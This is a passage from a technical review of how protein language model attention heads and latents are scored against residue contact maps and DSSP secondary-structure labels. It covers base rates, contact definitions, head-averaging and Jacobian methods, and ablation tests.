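A chain of length L has (L − 5)(L − 6)/2 pairs at separation 6 or more, which is 18,915 pairs for 200 residues and 77,815 for 400. The number of contacts grows much more slowly, because only a limited number of residues fit around each one. Assuming two contacts per residue, the 200-residue chain has 400 contacts and a base rate of 2.1%, and the 400-residue chain has 800 contacts and a base rate of 1.0%. For long chains, the rate is close to 4/L.

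The assumption of two contacts per residue is reasonable. An analysis of well-folded domains, cited in the same thread, found averages of 0.3L short-range, 0.4L medium-range and 1.2L long-range contacts, or 1.9L in total. Applying these averages to both lengths shows where the fall happens.

| Separation | Pairs (L = 200) | Base rate (L = 200) | Pairs (L = 400) | Base rate (L = 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
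| 6–11 | 1,149 | 5.2% | 2,349 | 5.1% |
| 12–23 | 2,190 | 3.7% | 4,590 | 3.5% |
| 24 or more | 15,576 | 1.5% | 70,876 | 0.7% |

The fraction of short- and medium-range pairs that are in contact hardly changes with chain length, because doubling the length roughly doubles both the pairs and the contacts. Almost all of the fall in the overall fraction comes from long-range pairs, whose number grows with the square of the length.

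A precision of 0.20 at separation 6 or more is therefore about 9 times chance in the 200-residue chain and 19 times chance in the 400-residue one. Chain length also affects comparisons between datasets. Lu and colleagues score heads on chains of up to 160 residues, while Vig and colleagues include proteins of up to 512. At two contacts per residue, the base rate would be 2.7% or more for the chains in the first set and 0.8% for a 512-residue protein. Vig and colleagues report 1.3% over all pairs in their dataset. If two heads had the same raw precision on these two sets, the one scored on the longer proteins would be further above chance. A study should give the base rate for the pairs it scored, using the same cutoff and separation filter.

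It should also say how it averaged across proteins. If the two example chains were a whole dataset, averaging their rates would give a base rate of 1.6%, while pooling their pairs would give 1.2%, because the long protein contributes most of the pairs.

Short chains are also a problem because they have few or no long-range contacts. From 9,896 domains, kad-ecoli fitted the number of long-range Cβ contacts as 1.81L − 80.75 for a domain of L residues. The fit is loose below 100 residues, but it gives about 28 contacts for a 60-residue domain. Precision at L takes the 60 highest-scored pairs, so even a perfect head could not score above 0.47. Instead, kad-ecoli proposes taking as many pairs as the structure has long-range contacts, which makes a perfect score possible for any protein that has at least one.

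### Contacts between copies of the same chain

Many proteins work as homo-oligomers, complexes of identical chains. Residue 40 of one copy may touch residue 120 of another even though the two positions are 30 Å apart within each chain. The two positions can still coevolve, and a language model's input is a single sequence that doesn't indicate which contacts are within a chain and which are between chains. If a head links 40 to 120, scoring it against a contact map computed from a single chain counts the link as an error.

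Anishchenko and colleagues measured how often this happens. They ran GREMLIN, a program that separates direct coevolution from the indirect kind that passes through a third residue, on 3,883 proteins with many related sequences. For each protein they kept the L/2 most strongly coupled pairs at sequence separations above 6. In the solved structures, 25% of these pairs were more than 5 Å apart and 3% were more than 15 Å apart. About 35% of the pairs beyond 15 Å touch across the interface between identical chains. In the enzyme P5CR (entry 1YQG), the pairing of two chains explains a cluster of apparently false contacts.

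That is only about 1% of all the strongly coupled pairs, so interface contacts will rarely change an average over many proteins. They can matter a lot for a single protein, or for a head that specialises in interfaces. The 35% may be slightly too high, because when an entry had several assemblies, the researchers used the one with the most coupled pairs in contact.

The fix is to take the smallest distance over all copies of the chain in the biological assembly:

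Dᵢⱼ = min over copies a and b of ‖xᵢ(a) − xⱼ(b)‖.

A scorer can count pairs that touch only between chains as positives, or mask them so that they neither penalise nor credit the head. Near the symmetry axis of a two-chain complex, a residue can touch its own copy in the other chain. The separation filter discards these contacts because their separation is 0, although they have nothing to do with helix geometry.

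Repeat proteins have sequences that contain several similar segments in a row. The similarity between segments creates correlations between residues that are not in contact, even across the chains of an assembly. Anishchenko and colleagues found that 62% of strongly coupled pairs in repeat proteins were contacts, compared with 75% overall. It makes sense to score repeat proteins separately.

### Contacts present in only one conformation

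Proteins move, and relatives within a family differ in shape, so residues that are apart in one structure can be in contact in another. In Anishchenko and colleagues' data, most coupled pairs 5 to 15 Å apart were within 5 Å in at least one related structure (81% according to the main text, 91% according to the abstract). Searching many structures makes chance matches more likely, but randomly chosen pairs moved into contact much less often. These pairs make up nearly a fifth of all strongly coupled pairs and are far more common than interface contacts. The 8 Å Cβ rule already counts some of them as contacts because it is looser than a 5 Å cutoff between heavy atoms.

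A protein language model learns from whole families, so a head may link two residues that touch in most relatives but not in the structure used for scoring. That structure may also lack a contact that appears in another solved state of the same protein. To account for this, *Coevolution of amino acid residues in the key photosynthetic enzyme Rubisco* measures each pair in both the activated and the unactivated enzyme and keeps the smaller distance.

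When the minimum distance is taken over structures, each extra structure can only add contacts, so heavily studied proteins end up with higher base rates than proteins with a single entry. A more cautious rule labels a pair positive if it is in contact in every available structure, negative if it is in contact in none, and masks the rest.

Scoring heads against the structure that agrees best with coevolution would be a mistake. Anishchenko and colleagues show that the coupled pairs in the ribosomal protein L24 fit entry 4V8H better than 4V9H, even though 4V9H has the better resolution. That comparison is useful for improving a structure, but using it to choose one for scoring would favour any head that tracks coevolution.

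### Distances instead of a yes or no

An 8 Å cutoff counts a pair 7.9 Å apart as a contact but not a pair 8.1 Å apart, although that 0.2 Å difference is smaller than the uncertainty in many structures. Setlur and colleagues compared seven AlphaFold predictions with crystal structures of the same proteins and found a median root-mean-square distance between matched atoms of 0.44 Å. If residues filled space evenly, there would be about three-eighths as many pairs between 7.5 and 8.5 Å as contacts under 8 Å. A fair number of pairs could therefore be contacts in one good structure of a protein but not in another.

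The simplest check is to repeat the score at 7 and 9 Å. If two heads change places, the difference between them was too small to interpret. A scorer can also replace the sharp cutoff with a smooth one, for example

wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp((dᵢⱼ − 8) / 0.5)).

A pair at 7.9 Å then gets a weight of 0.55 and a pair at 8.1 Å gets 0.45, while pairs at 6 and 10 Å get 0.98 and 0.02. Precision becomes the average weight of the pairs the head picks, and the base rate becomes the average weight of all scored pairs.

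Distance bins keep more information than a binary contact label. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* points out that a contact map is a distance map collapsed into two bins. Using more bins, such as under 8 Å, 8 to 12 Å, 12 to 20 Å and beyond 20 Å, shows how far apart the wrongly picked pairs are. Suppose two heads each pick 200 pairs, 80 of them in contact. The first head's other 120 pairs are all between 8 and 12 Å, and the second head's are all beyond 20 Å. Both heads have a precision of 0.40, even though the first head's errors are all near misses and most of the second head's picks are badly wrong.

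Correlating a head's weights with the raw distances can mislead. About 98% of the scored pairs in a 200-residue protein are not contacts, so the correlation depends mostly on whether the head gives more weight to pairs at 30 Å than to pairs at 40 Å. Treating every distance above 20 Å as 20 Å reduces the problem.

Latents with one value per residue need labels that also have one value per residue. For each residue, Setlur and colleagues count the residues outside the local window that lie within 8 or 12 Å, and average the sequence separations of those neighbours. For one latent in layer 4, the average sequence separation of neighbours within 12 Å was the strongest geometric predictor of where it fires.

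## Scoring attention heads against contact maps

Scoring an attention head against contacts means measuring how well its L × L table of weights matches a protein's contact map. One common method keeps only the head's strongest weights and computes the share that join residues in contact. The other ranks all pairs in a protein by weight and computes the share of the top-ranked pairs that are in contact. The same model can score well on the first measure and poorly on the second.

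### The share of strong attention on contacts

In 2020 Vig and colleagues applied the first kind of score to five protein language models. For each head they computed

p = Σ f(i, j) · 1[aᵢⱼ > θ] / Σ 1[aᵢⱼ > θ],

where both sums run over every pair of positions in every protein. The function f(i, j) is 1 if residues i and j are in contact and 0 otherwise, and 1[aᵢⱼ > θ] is 1 if the attention weight exceeds the threshold θ and 0 otherwise.

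Vig and colleagues set θ to 0.3. The weights from one position sum to 1, so at most three of them can exceed 0.3. They pooled 5,000 proteins and ignored any head with fewer than 100 weights above 0.3, because a share computed from only a few weights would be mostly noise.

| Model | Heads | Training sequences | Best head's share on contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtXLNet | 480 | 216 million | 44.5% |
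| TapeBert | 144 | 31 million | 44.7% |
| ProtAlbert | 768 | 216 million | 55.7% |
| ProtBert | 480 | 216 million | 58.5% |
| ProtBert-BFD | 480 | 2.1 billion | 63.2% |

The base rate was 1.3%, so the best heads, which are in the deepest layers, were 34 to 49 times better than chance. ProtBert and ProtBert-BFD have the same architecture and size, so the gap between them probably comes from the training data, though one pair of models is too little evidence to be sure.

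The score measures precision but not recall. A head with only 100 strong weights across 5,000 proteins could get a perfect score while missing almost every contact. A head that spreads its attention thinly may get no score at all. For example, in a 200-residue protein where each residue has four contact partners, a head could give each partner a weight of 0.05 and every other position about 0.004. These weights separate contacts from non-contacts perfectly, but none of them comes near the 0.3 cutoff.

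An alternative score in the paper's appendix drops the threshold and weights each pair by its attention, Σ f(i, j) aᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢⱼ. The thinly spread head would then score 0.20, which is well above the base rate but still doesn't reflect that the head ranks every contact above every other pair.

### Testing the share against chance

The highest score among 144 heads will be somewhat high even if no head tracks contacts. To allow for this, Vig and colleagues ran a two-proportion z-test for each head, comparing the share of its strong weights on contacts with the share of all pairs that are contacts. The number of pairs is enormous, so the test is close to

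z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the base rate and n is the head's number of strong weights. They then applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of heads tested. The ten best heads in every model passed with p below 0.00001.

A head can easily pass this test even when most of its strong attention misses contacts. A TapeBert head with 100 strong weights, 6 of them on contacts, has z = 4.1 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.000017, which is still only 0.002 when multiplied by 144. The test also treats every strong weight as an independent observation, when many come from the same protein or are the two directions of the same pair, so the true p-values are larger. These problems don't cast doubt on a result of 45% against 1.3%, but they do make the size of the share more important than its significance.

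A null model gives a second check. Vig and colleagues first considered a model with random parameters and a model trained on shuffled sequences, but neither produced any weight above 0.3. With random parameters, the products of queries and keys are probably similar, so the weights are nearly equal, at about 0.005 each in a 200-residue protein. For one weight to reach 0.3 while the others stayed equal, its scaled product would have to be 4.4 higher than the rest. The absence of strong weights suggests that strong attention comes from training on real sequences. But these null models can't show whether strong attention would land on contacts by chance, because with no weights above 0.3 the score is zero divided by zero.

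They therefore kept the trained model and shuffled its weights. If position i gives weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0 to five positions, the null model might give 0.2, 0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Each head keeps the same number of strong weights, but they land on random positions, so its score should fall to about the base rate. (Another option is to leave the weights alone and shuffle the labels.)

Shuffling also destroys any preference for a particular sequence separation. About 5% of residue pairs 6 to 11 positions apart are in contact, so a head that attended to a random residue in that range would score about 5% and beat the shuffled version. That preference alone would not explain a score of 45%.

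### Ranking every pair of residues

The second kind of score needs no threshold. In contact prediction, the standard version is precision at L, the share of contacts among the L highest-scoring pairs, where L is the number of residues in the protein. For long-range contacts in a 200-residue protein, random guessing would get about 1.5% of the 200 pairs right. Precision at L/2 and L/5 uses shorter lists, which usually contain a higher share of contacts.

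Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, developed the procedure that most later work follows. Their main model was ESM-1b, a predecessor of ESM-2 with 650 million parameters and 660 heads. They first made each head's map symmetric, since contact is mutual and attention is not:

sᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ.

They then applied the average product correction (APC), which coevolution researchers had long used on their own scores. It estimates how high each pair would score if its two positions had no special connection, and subtracts that amount:

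cᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ − rᵢrⱼ / t.

Here rᵢ is the sum of row i in the symmetric table and t is the sum of the whole table. Some positions receive a lot of attention from across the sequence, which raises the score of every pair they belong to. The correction removes most of this effect.

In a made-up example of an attention head on four residues, residues 1 and 2 attend to each other, and every residue attends strongly to residue 4.

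| Attention from | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Adding the two directions gives row sums of 1.8, 1.8, 1.4 and 3.0, which total 8. The background for residues 1 and 2 is 1.8 × 1.8 / 8 = 0.405.

| Pair | Symmetric score | Background | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
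| 1 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.405 | 0.195 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.3 | 0.315 | −0.015 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.7 | 0.675 | 0.025 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.3 | 0.315 | −0.015 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.7 | 0.675 | 0.025 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.075 |

Before the correction, two pairs that include residue 4 rank above the pair that is specifically linked. Afterwards, the linked pair is clearly first.

### Fitting many heads together

The last step combines the heads by logistic regression. For each pair of residues it computes

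P(contact) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − Σₕ wₕcᵢⱼ⁽ʰ⁾)),

where cᵢⱼ⁽ʰ⁾ is the corrected score from head h. Fitting chooses the constant b and one weight wₕ per head to match known contacts, with the same kind of penalty that makes an SAE's code sparse, so many of the weights end up at exactly zero. The language model itself does not change. Rao and colleagues fitted the weights on 20 proteins, kept another 20 for validation and tested on 14,842.

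They also used the regression only to choose heads, then discarded its weights and averaged the chosen heads' maps, to separate the effect of fitting from what the heads already contain. The table gives long-range precision in per cent. GREMLIN, the coevolution program described earlier, fits a separate model to each protein's alignment.

| Method | L | L/2 | L/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 29.3 | 38.1 | 50.0 |
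| Average of 5 heads | 35.0 | 45.2 | 57.3 |
| Average of 10 heads | 38.5 | 49.4 | 61.1 |
| Regression fitted on 1 protein | 39.2 | 50.6 | 63.0 |
| Regression fitted on 20 proteins | 41.1 | 53.3 | 66.1 |
| GREMLIN, from ESM-1b's training sequences | 31.3 | 43.1 | 55.5 |
| GREMLIN, from larger alignments | 39.3 | 52.2 | 62.8 |

One attention head comes close to GREMLIN when both use the same sequences, and the full regression beats GREMLIN even when GREMLIN uses larger alignments.

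The results give little support to the worry that a regression fitted to structures learns about contacts itself instead of finding them in the model. Fitting the regression to one labelled protein gives a precision at L within two points of that from fitting it to twenty. In a separate comparison, a supervised model trained on 700 times as many structures reached 20.1%, compared with 18.6% for the regression. Rao and colleagues also found that contact precision rises steadily as a model gets better at predicting hidden residues, as expected if the contacts come from language-model training.

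The precision of a fitted combination measures how well a simple formula can recover contacts from all the heads together, so researchers have to score a particular head alone to describe it. Suppose head A scores contacts highly but also scores some false pairs highly, such as matching positions in a repeat protein, and head B scores only those false pairs highly. The regression can give A a positive weight and B a negative one, so that the false pairs cancel. Head B then improves the prediction even though its own precision is close to zero. If two heads have almost identical maps, the penalty may keep one and drop the other, so a head with a weight of zero may still score contacts highly.

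The two kinds of score can diverge widely. TapeBert's best head put 44.7% of its strong attention on contacts, but when Rao and colleagues fitted a regression to all its heads, long-range precision at L was only 11.2%, compared with 34.1% for ProtBert-BFD. The two models were fairly close on the first score but differ by a factor of three on the second. The datasets differ, but the main reason is probably that the first score counts only a head's strong links, however few and at any range, while precision at L is calculated from L long-range predictions for every protein.

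### Reading contacts from the model's outputs

All these methods need some labelled proteins, if only to find the right heads. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) introduces the categorical Jacobian, which needs no labelled proteins and does not use attention. It alters the input one residue at a time and records how the model's outputs change.

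The outputs are logits, the raw scores for each amino-acid type that the model converts into probabilities. For amino-acid types a and b,

J(i, a, j, b) = (logit of b at j, with residue i changed to a) − (logit of b at j, in the original sequence).

Residues 20 and 75 in the earlier example attract each other because they have opposite charges. If ESM-2 has learned this, replacing a positive residue at 20 with a negative one should raise the logits of positive residues at 75 and lower those of negative ones. If two positions have no connection, replacing the residue at one should barely change the logits at the other.

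This gives a 20 × 20 block of numbers for each pair of positions. After centring the values, the method takes the square root of the sum of squares over each block, which leaves one number per pair. Symmetrising these numbers and applying the average product correction then produces a predicted contact map. The method has to substitute actual amino acids. Zhang and colleagues found that nudging the input slightly, as in an ordinary derivative, hardly affects ESM-2's output and gives a worse map.

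The same Jacobian calculation on a linear coevolution model returns exactly that model's coupling parameters, so the two models can be compared directly. On 1,431 proteins, the Jacobian of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 had an average long-range precision at L/2 of 0.80, against 0.67 for the linear model. The supervised predictor built on ESM-2's attention maps, which developed from the regression by Rao and colleagues, scored higher than both, at 0.87.

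The Jacobian supports a stronger conclusion than an attention map that matches the contact map, because it measures how changing residue i alters the model's prediction at residue j. This effect is largest for pairs in contact. The Jacobian does not show which heads or layers produce this effect.

### Averaging a few heads in one pass

Each residue has 19 possible substitutions, so computing the Jacobian for a 200-residue protein takes 3,800 passes through the model, plus one for the original sequence. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, argues that most of this work is unnecessary because a small cluster of heads already holds the same information.

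The method ranks every head by long-range precision at L/2 on ten labelled proteins, then averages the corrected maps of the ten best heads. Predicting contacts for a new protein takes one pass through the model and no fitted weights. On the same hardware, this was about 150 times faster than the Jacobian for ESM-2 with 35 million parameters and about 1,600 times faster for the version with 3 billion parameters.

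Thorstenson first compared the methods on 200 proteins from the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues. ESM-2 had probably seen many of these sequences, or close relatives, during training. The second test set was meant to exclude such proteins. It started with 553 targets from CAMEO, which continuously tests structure prediction on newly released PDB entries. All 553 were deposited from September 2022 onwards, after ESM-2's training sequences were released. Thorstenson kept only targets with no match in UniRef50, a clustered version of UniProt, at 50% identity over 80% of the target's length. This left 56 targets, 39 of which had at least 75 residues. Thorstenson used ten of these 39 to select the heads and the other 29 to test them.

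| Method, ESM-2 with 650 million parameters | 200 benchmark proteins | 29 leakage-clean proteins | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.678 | 0.396 | 28 |
| Categorical Jacobian | 0.733 | 0.369 | 36 |
| Average of ten heads | 0.762 | 0.459 | 30 |

The average scored higher than the Jacobian on both sets, by 3 points and by 9. To test the larger gap, Thorstenson computed the difference between the methods for each of the 29 proteins, then resampled 29 proteins with replacement 10,000 times. The mean difference was zero or less in fewer than one resample in a thousand. Resampling whole proteins avoids treating links within a protein as independent. The average also scored higher with three other models, but these are not independent confirmations because they used the same 29 proteins.

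The drop of 30 to 36 points for the two main methods is harder to interpret. It could mean that high scores on earlier benchmarks came mostly from memorized training sequences. Thorstenson calls the drop only an upper bound on the effect of memorization, because the CAMEO proteins may also be harder. The contact labels also changed, from Cβ distances on the benchmark to Cα distances on CAMEO, with the same 8 Å cutoff.

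The filter itself probably makes contacts in the new proteins harder to predict. A protein without a match at 50% identity has few close relatives in the database, so the model had little coevolution to learn from, whether or not it memorised anything. Most natural proteins in the PDB have a UniProt sequence, so the proteins that pass the filter may include many artificial proteins with no evolutionary history. To measure memorisation alone, a study would need seen and unseen proteins with similar lengths, similar numbers of relatives and the same contact definition.

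The average needs ten labelled proteins to select its heads, while the Jacobian needs none. When Thorstenson averaged heads without using labels, precision on the clean set was 0.163 for all 660 heads and 0.303 for those in the last 30% of layers. Both are below the Jacobian's 0.369, so the average's gain comes from selecting heads, and the Jacobian remains the better choice when there are no labels.

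How the selected heads are combined matters less. A regression fitted on 50 proteins reached 0.457 on the clean set, about the same as the plain average. (Thorstenson writes that Rao and colleagues found the plain average better than their regression, but Rao and colleagues' results show the reverse, with 38.5% at L for the average and 41.1% for the regression.) The average product correction also made almost no difference, changing precision by at most 0.4 points. The made-up head above shows why the correction can matter, but ESM-2's best contact heads seem to have little background left to remove.

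Averaging helps partly because different heads are best for different proteins. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, the best head overall was also the best head for only 45% of proteins. In the 8-million-parameter version, it was the best for 69%, and the average of ten heads scored lower than the best single head (0.211 against 0.249). Always averaging ten heads is therefore a poor default for small models.

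Neither method worked on ProGen2, a family of models that predict each residue only from those before it. The best head in the largest version reached 0.193 on the benchmark, and the average of ten heads reached 0.112. Thorstenson suggests that contact heads may depend on training with context from both sides of a residue, but tested only two models trained without it, both from the ProGen2 family.

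Precision values from different papers are hard to compare even when they share a benchmark. Thorstenson's Jacobian reached 0.742 with the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, while Zhang and colleagues reported 0.80 for the same model. Apart from the smaller sample, a likely reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues, according to Thorstenson, defined contacts with a looser cutoff of 10 Å between Cα atoms.

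### Matching contacts and being used

A high score shows that a head's weights resemble a contact map, but not that the model relies on the head. Vig and colleagues call their analysis "purely associative" for this reason. Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025), in *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design*, likewise point out that attention in models that generate proteins may capture the relevant interactions without the model using them to choose residues.

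A head can attend perfectly to contacts and still have little or no effect on the model's output. The head adds Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ to the information at position i, where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j and vⱼ is a vector computed from position j. This sum has little or no effect if the vectors are close to zero or if later layers don't use the direction they point in. Removing the head's output and measuring what gets worse tests directly whether the model relies on it.

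Lu and colleagues scored attention heads against contact maps in RumiFold, the chat model they fine-tuned to fold proteins. RumiFold is built on Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model with 1,152 attention heads. Training keeps the original weights frozen and adjusts only small added matrices called adapters. The head analysis focused mainly on RumiFold-Struct, a version trained only to fold.

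They scored each head by how well its attention weights separated contacts from non-contacts, measured by AUROC, among residue pairs at least six positions apart in 24 held-out chains. After training, 39 heads scored above 0.85. With the adapters switched off, the best head reached only 0.67, so the contact heads came from learning to fold. Some of the knowledge of proteins came from ESM-C, a frozen protein language model that supplies the input for each residue and may already encode many of the contacts.

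Lu and colleagues then set the output of selected heads to zero and measured folding accuracy using lDDT, the score that pLDDT estimates, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Heads removed from RumiFold-Struct | lDDT |
|---|---|
| None | 0.836 |
| Four best contact heads | 0.677 |
| Four random heads, mean of ten draws | 0.832 |

Removing the four best contact heads lowers the score by 0.16. Removing four random heads barely changes it, and the score stayed at or above 0.805 in all ten random draws. This is good evidence that the model uses the four contact heads to fold proteins, which a comparison with a contact map could not have shown. The size of the effect varies a lot between versions of the model. The same procedure lowered the full RumiFold's score from 0.826 to 0.444, but the score of a version fine-tuned to predict protein function fell only from 0.851 to 0.795.

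The contact score is also a poor guide to how much the other heads matter for folding. When Lu and colleagues removed 32 or more heads, removing the lowest-scoring ones did at least as much damage as removing the highest-scoring ones. Evidently, folding depends on many heads that look nothing like a contact map.

In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues found heads that match contacts but seem not to matter when RumiFold answers questions about its own predicted structure, such as the distance between two residues. Ten heads were contact heads in all eight trained versions they examined. When the original Qwen model reads ordinary text, seven of the ten also attend from a word fragment to an earlier copy of it. Lu and colleagues switched off different groups of heads while RumiFold read a question, leaving the folded structure intact.

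| Heads removed while reading the question | Mean distance error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 Å |
| Seven contact heads that also match repeated text | 6.6 Å |
| Seven random heads from the same layers | 2.6 Å |
| Three contact heads that do not match repeated text | 2.6 Å |

Without the seven heads, the model could still identify the residue at a given position 96% of the time, so the damage was specific to geometry. Zeroing an output can disrupt a model simply because later layers never receive a zero there in normal use. But replacing the seven outputs with their average values increased the error nearly as much, by 3.7 Å more than for random heads, compared with 4.1 Å for zeroing.

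Removing the other three heads changed nothing, although all three track contacts in every version. Other heads may supply the same information when these three are gone, or the model may not use these three for these questions. Removing the seven heads that matter so much for answering questions lowers lDDT by only 0.03 to 0.04 in the full RumiFold, compared with 0.18 in the versions trained only to fold. A claim that a head is used therefore has to specify the model and the task. For ESM-2, the corresponding experiment would remove its contact heads and measure how much worse it predicts hidden residues.

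## Secondary structure and solvent accessibility

Secondary structure and solvent accessibility are labels for single residues, so they can be compared directly with a latent's values. Standard programs compute both quickly from coordinates, but the choice of program, settings and cutoff can change a latent's score.

### From hydrogen bonds to helices and strands

The standard program for secondary structure is DSSP, which Wolfgang Kabsch and Chris Sander published in 1983. It calculates secondary structure from the coordinates of a solved or predicted structure, rather than predicting it, by working out which backbone atoms share hydrogen bonds. In such a bond, the hydrogen on one residue's nitrogen sits close to another residue's oxygen.

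Many structure files omit hydrogens, so DSSP adds them itself. According to CMBI's *DSSP 3*, the documentation of an earlier version, the program discards any hydrogens in the file and places a new one 1 Å from each backbone nitrogen, in the direction opposite to the neighbouring C=O bond.

For each C=O group and each N–H group, DSSP then computes an electrostatic energy from four distances in ångströms:

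E = 0.42 × 0.20 × 332 × (1/r(ON) + 1/r(CH) − 1/r(OH) − 1/r(CN)) kcal/mol.

The 0.42 and 0.20 are partial charges on the two groups, and 332 converts the result to kilocalories per mole. The first two terms are repulsions and the last two are attractions. The groups count as bonded if E is below −0.5. With all four atoms in a straight line and the hydrogen 1.9 Å from the oxygen, E is −2.9. At 3.9 Å it is still −0.57, so the threshold is generous, and small errors in the coordinates rarely cause a bond in the middle of a helix to be missed.

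DSSP builds helices from turns. An n-turn at residue i is a hydrogen bond from the C=O of residue i to the N–H of residue i + n, where n is 3, 4 or 5. Two consecutive n-turns, at i − 1 and i, make residues i to i + n − 1 a helix. DSSP builds strands from bridges, which are patterns of hydrogen bonds that link two stretches of chain side by side.

PDB-REDO, the project that maintains DSSP, publishes part of the DSSP output for entry 3kew, a bacterial enzyme. In the first eight residues, the C=O of residue 3 bonds to the N–H of residue 6 (−1.2 kcal/mol), and the C=O of residue 4 bonds to the N–H of residue 7 (−2.0 kcal/mol). These are two consecutive 3-turns, so residues 4, 5 and 6 form a short helix. Residue 4 also bonds to residue 8, making a 4-turn. A single 4-turn is not enough for a helix, but residue 7 lies inside the turn, so DSSP labels it "turn".

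Residue 2 bonds to residues 33 and 35, one on each side of residue 34, so residues 2 and 34 form a bridge. Residues 3 and 35 form the next bridge, and two bridges in a row make a strand. Residue 3 is in the strand even though neither of its groups takes part in the bonds that define its bridge.

Recent versions of DSSP give each residue one of nine states.

| Code | State | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| H | Alpha helix | Consecutive 4-turns |
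| G | 3-10 helix | Consecutive 3-turns |
| I | Pi helix | Consecutive 5-turns |
| E | Strand | Consecutive bridges |
| B | Isolated bridge | One bridge alone |
| T | Turn | Inside an n-turn but not in a helix |
| S | Bend | The chain changes direction by more than 70° |
| P | Polyproline helix | Backbone angles near −75° and 145° |
| Blank | Loop | None of the above |

The polyproline helix is a stretched spiral with no hydrogen bonds along it, so the hydrogen-bond rules can't find it. Mansiaux, Joseph and colleagues noted in *Assignment of PolyProline II Conformation and Analysis of Sequence* (2011) that the most widely used programs could not assign it. DSSP added it in 2021, according to the review *Advancements in one-dimensional protein structure prediction using machine learning and deep learning*. The rule uses the two rotation angles of each residue's backbone. In *pdbrust 0.7.0*,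 an independent reimplementation documented on Docs.rs, these angles must be within 29° of their targets for at least two residues in a row, in a region that would otherwise be loop.

The program version therefore matters when scoring a latent against the full set of states. A latent that fires on polyproline helices would look like a loop detector if the labels came from an old version. Pi helix labels also depend on the version. *Facilities that make the PDB data collection more powerful* dates their assignment to a rewrite of the program in about 2009.

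Labels read from the output file can also be misaligned with the model's tokens, because DSSP adds an extra line wherever the chain breaks and counts that line in its own numbering. In one of CMBI's examples, residue 40 is followed by residue 60, and a single line marked "!" stands in for the 19 missing residues. A blank state means that DSSP classified the residue as a loop, so the residue should be scored as a negative rather than masked like an unresolved residue.

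### Reducing the states to three

Most studies reduce the states to helix, strand and coil. The usual rule counts H, G and I as helix, E and B as strand, and everything else as coil. A stricter rule keeps only H and E. The two rules give different labels to the start of 3kew (C stands for coil):

| Residue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amino acid | L | T | K | L | Y | Y | E | D |
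| DSSP state | blank | E | E | G | G | G | T | blank |
| Usual reduction | C | E | E | H | H | H | C | C |
| Only H and E | C | E | E | C | C | C | C | C |

A latent that fires on residues 4, 5 and 6 has a precision of 1 for helix under the usual rule and 0 under the strict one.

Other rules fall in between. *An integrated Java tool for generating amino acid sequence alignments* counts isolated bridges as unstructured, and *SOMSpec as a General Purpose Validated Self-Organising Map Tool* leaves pi helices out of the helix class. Neither choice changes the class of many residues, because both states are rare. The choice about 3-10 helices matters more, since they are more common and often only three or four residues long.

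The reduction also determines the base rate. According to Birkbeck's course page on helices, which cites Kabsch and Sander, 32 to 38% of residues in globular proteins are in helices. A latent that fired on every residue would therefore have a precision of about 0.35 for helix and an F1 of about 0.52.

### Disagreements at the ends of helices

STRIDE, an alternative program from 1995, combines hydrogen-bond energies with the backbone's rotation angles. P-SEA uses only distances and angles between Cα atoms, so it works on structures that lack the rest of the backbone. All three programs usually give the same assignment in the middle of a long helix but can differ at its ends.

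Suppose that in a stretch of 16 residues, the C=O of each residue from 3 to 9 bonds to the N–H four residues further along. DSSP labels residues 4 to 12 as helix. Residues 3 and 13 each take part in one of the bonds, but DSSP's rule excludes the first and last residues of the pattern. STRIDE can add an end residue if that residue's backbone angles fit, so it might include residue 13. P-SEA could include both end residues if their Cα atoms lie on the helix's spiral.

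| Program | Possible labels for residues 1 to 16 |
|---|---|
| DSSP | `CCCHHHHHHHHHCCCC` |
| STRIDE | `CCCHHHHHHHHHHCCC` |
| P-SEA | `CCHHHHHHHHHHHCCC` |

The ends of real helices are also often irregular. According to the Birkbeck page, they can contain a single bond of the 3-10 or pi type, so there may be no sharp boundary. *Secondary structure assignment that accurately reflects physical and evolutionary characteristics* calls secondary structure partly a human construction, because the assignment depends on the definition. In the benchmark for the Java alignment tool, DSSP and another program, ASSP, agreed on around 90% of residues in each of the three states. A latent that matched one program perfectly would therefore lose about a tenth of its score against the other.

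These differences barely affect the score of a latent that fires all along helices, but they can sharply lower the score of one that fires only on helix caps, the residues at the helix boundaries. Such latents are plausible because some amino acids are much more common at caps than elsewhere, so recognising a cap helps a model predict hidden residues.

In the example, a latent that fires only on residue 3 has a precision of 0 for helix with DSSP or STRIDE labels and 1 with P-SEA labels. It also scores 0 against a DSSP-based label for the first residue of each helix, because DSSP starts the helix at residue 4.

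A better test records how far each firing lies from the nearest DSSP helix start. If nearly all firings fall one residue before the start, the latent is a precise cap detector whose position differs by one residue from DSSP's convention. Accepting any firing within one residue of the start also handles this offset, but it raises the base rate from 2.5% to 7.5% of residues in a 200-residue protein with five helices.

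### Measuring how exposed a residue is

Solvent accessibility measures how much of a residue's surface is exposed to water. The usual calculation treats a water molecule as a ball of radius 1.4 Å and rolls it over the protein's atoms. The centre of the ball traces out the accessible surface.

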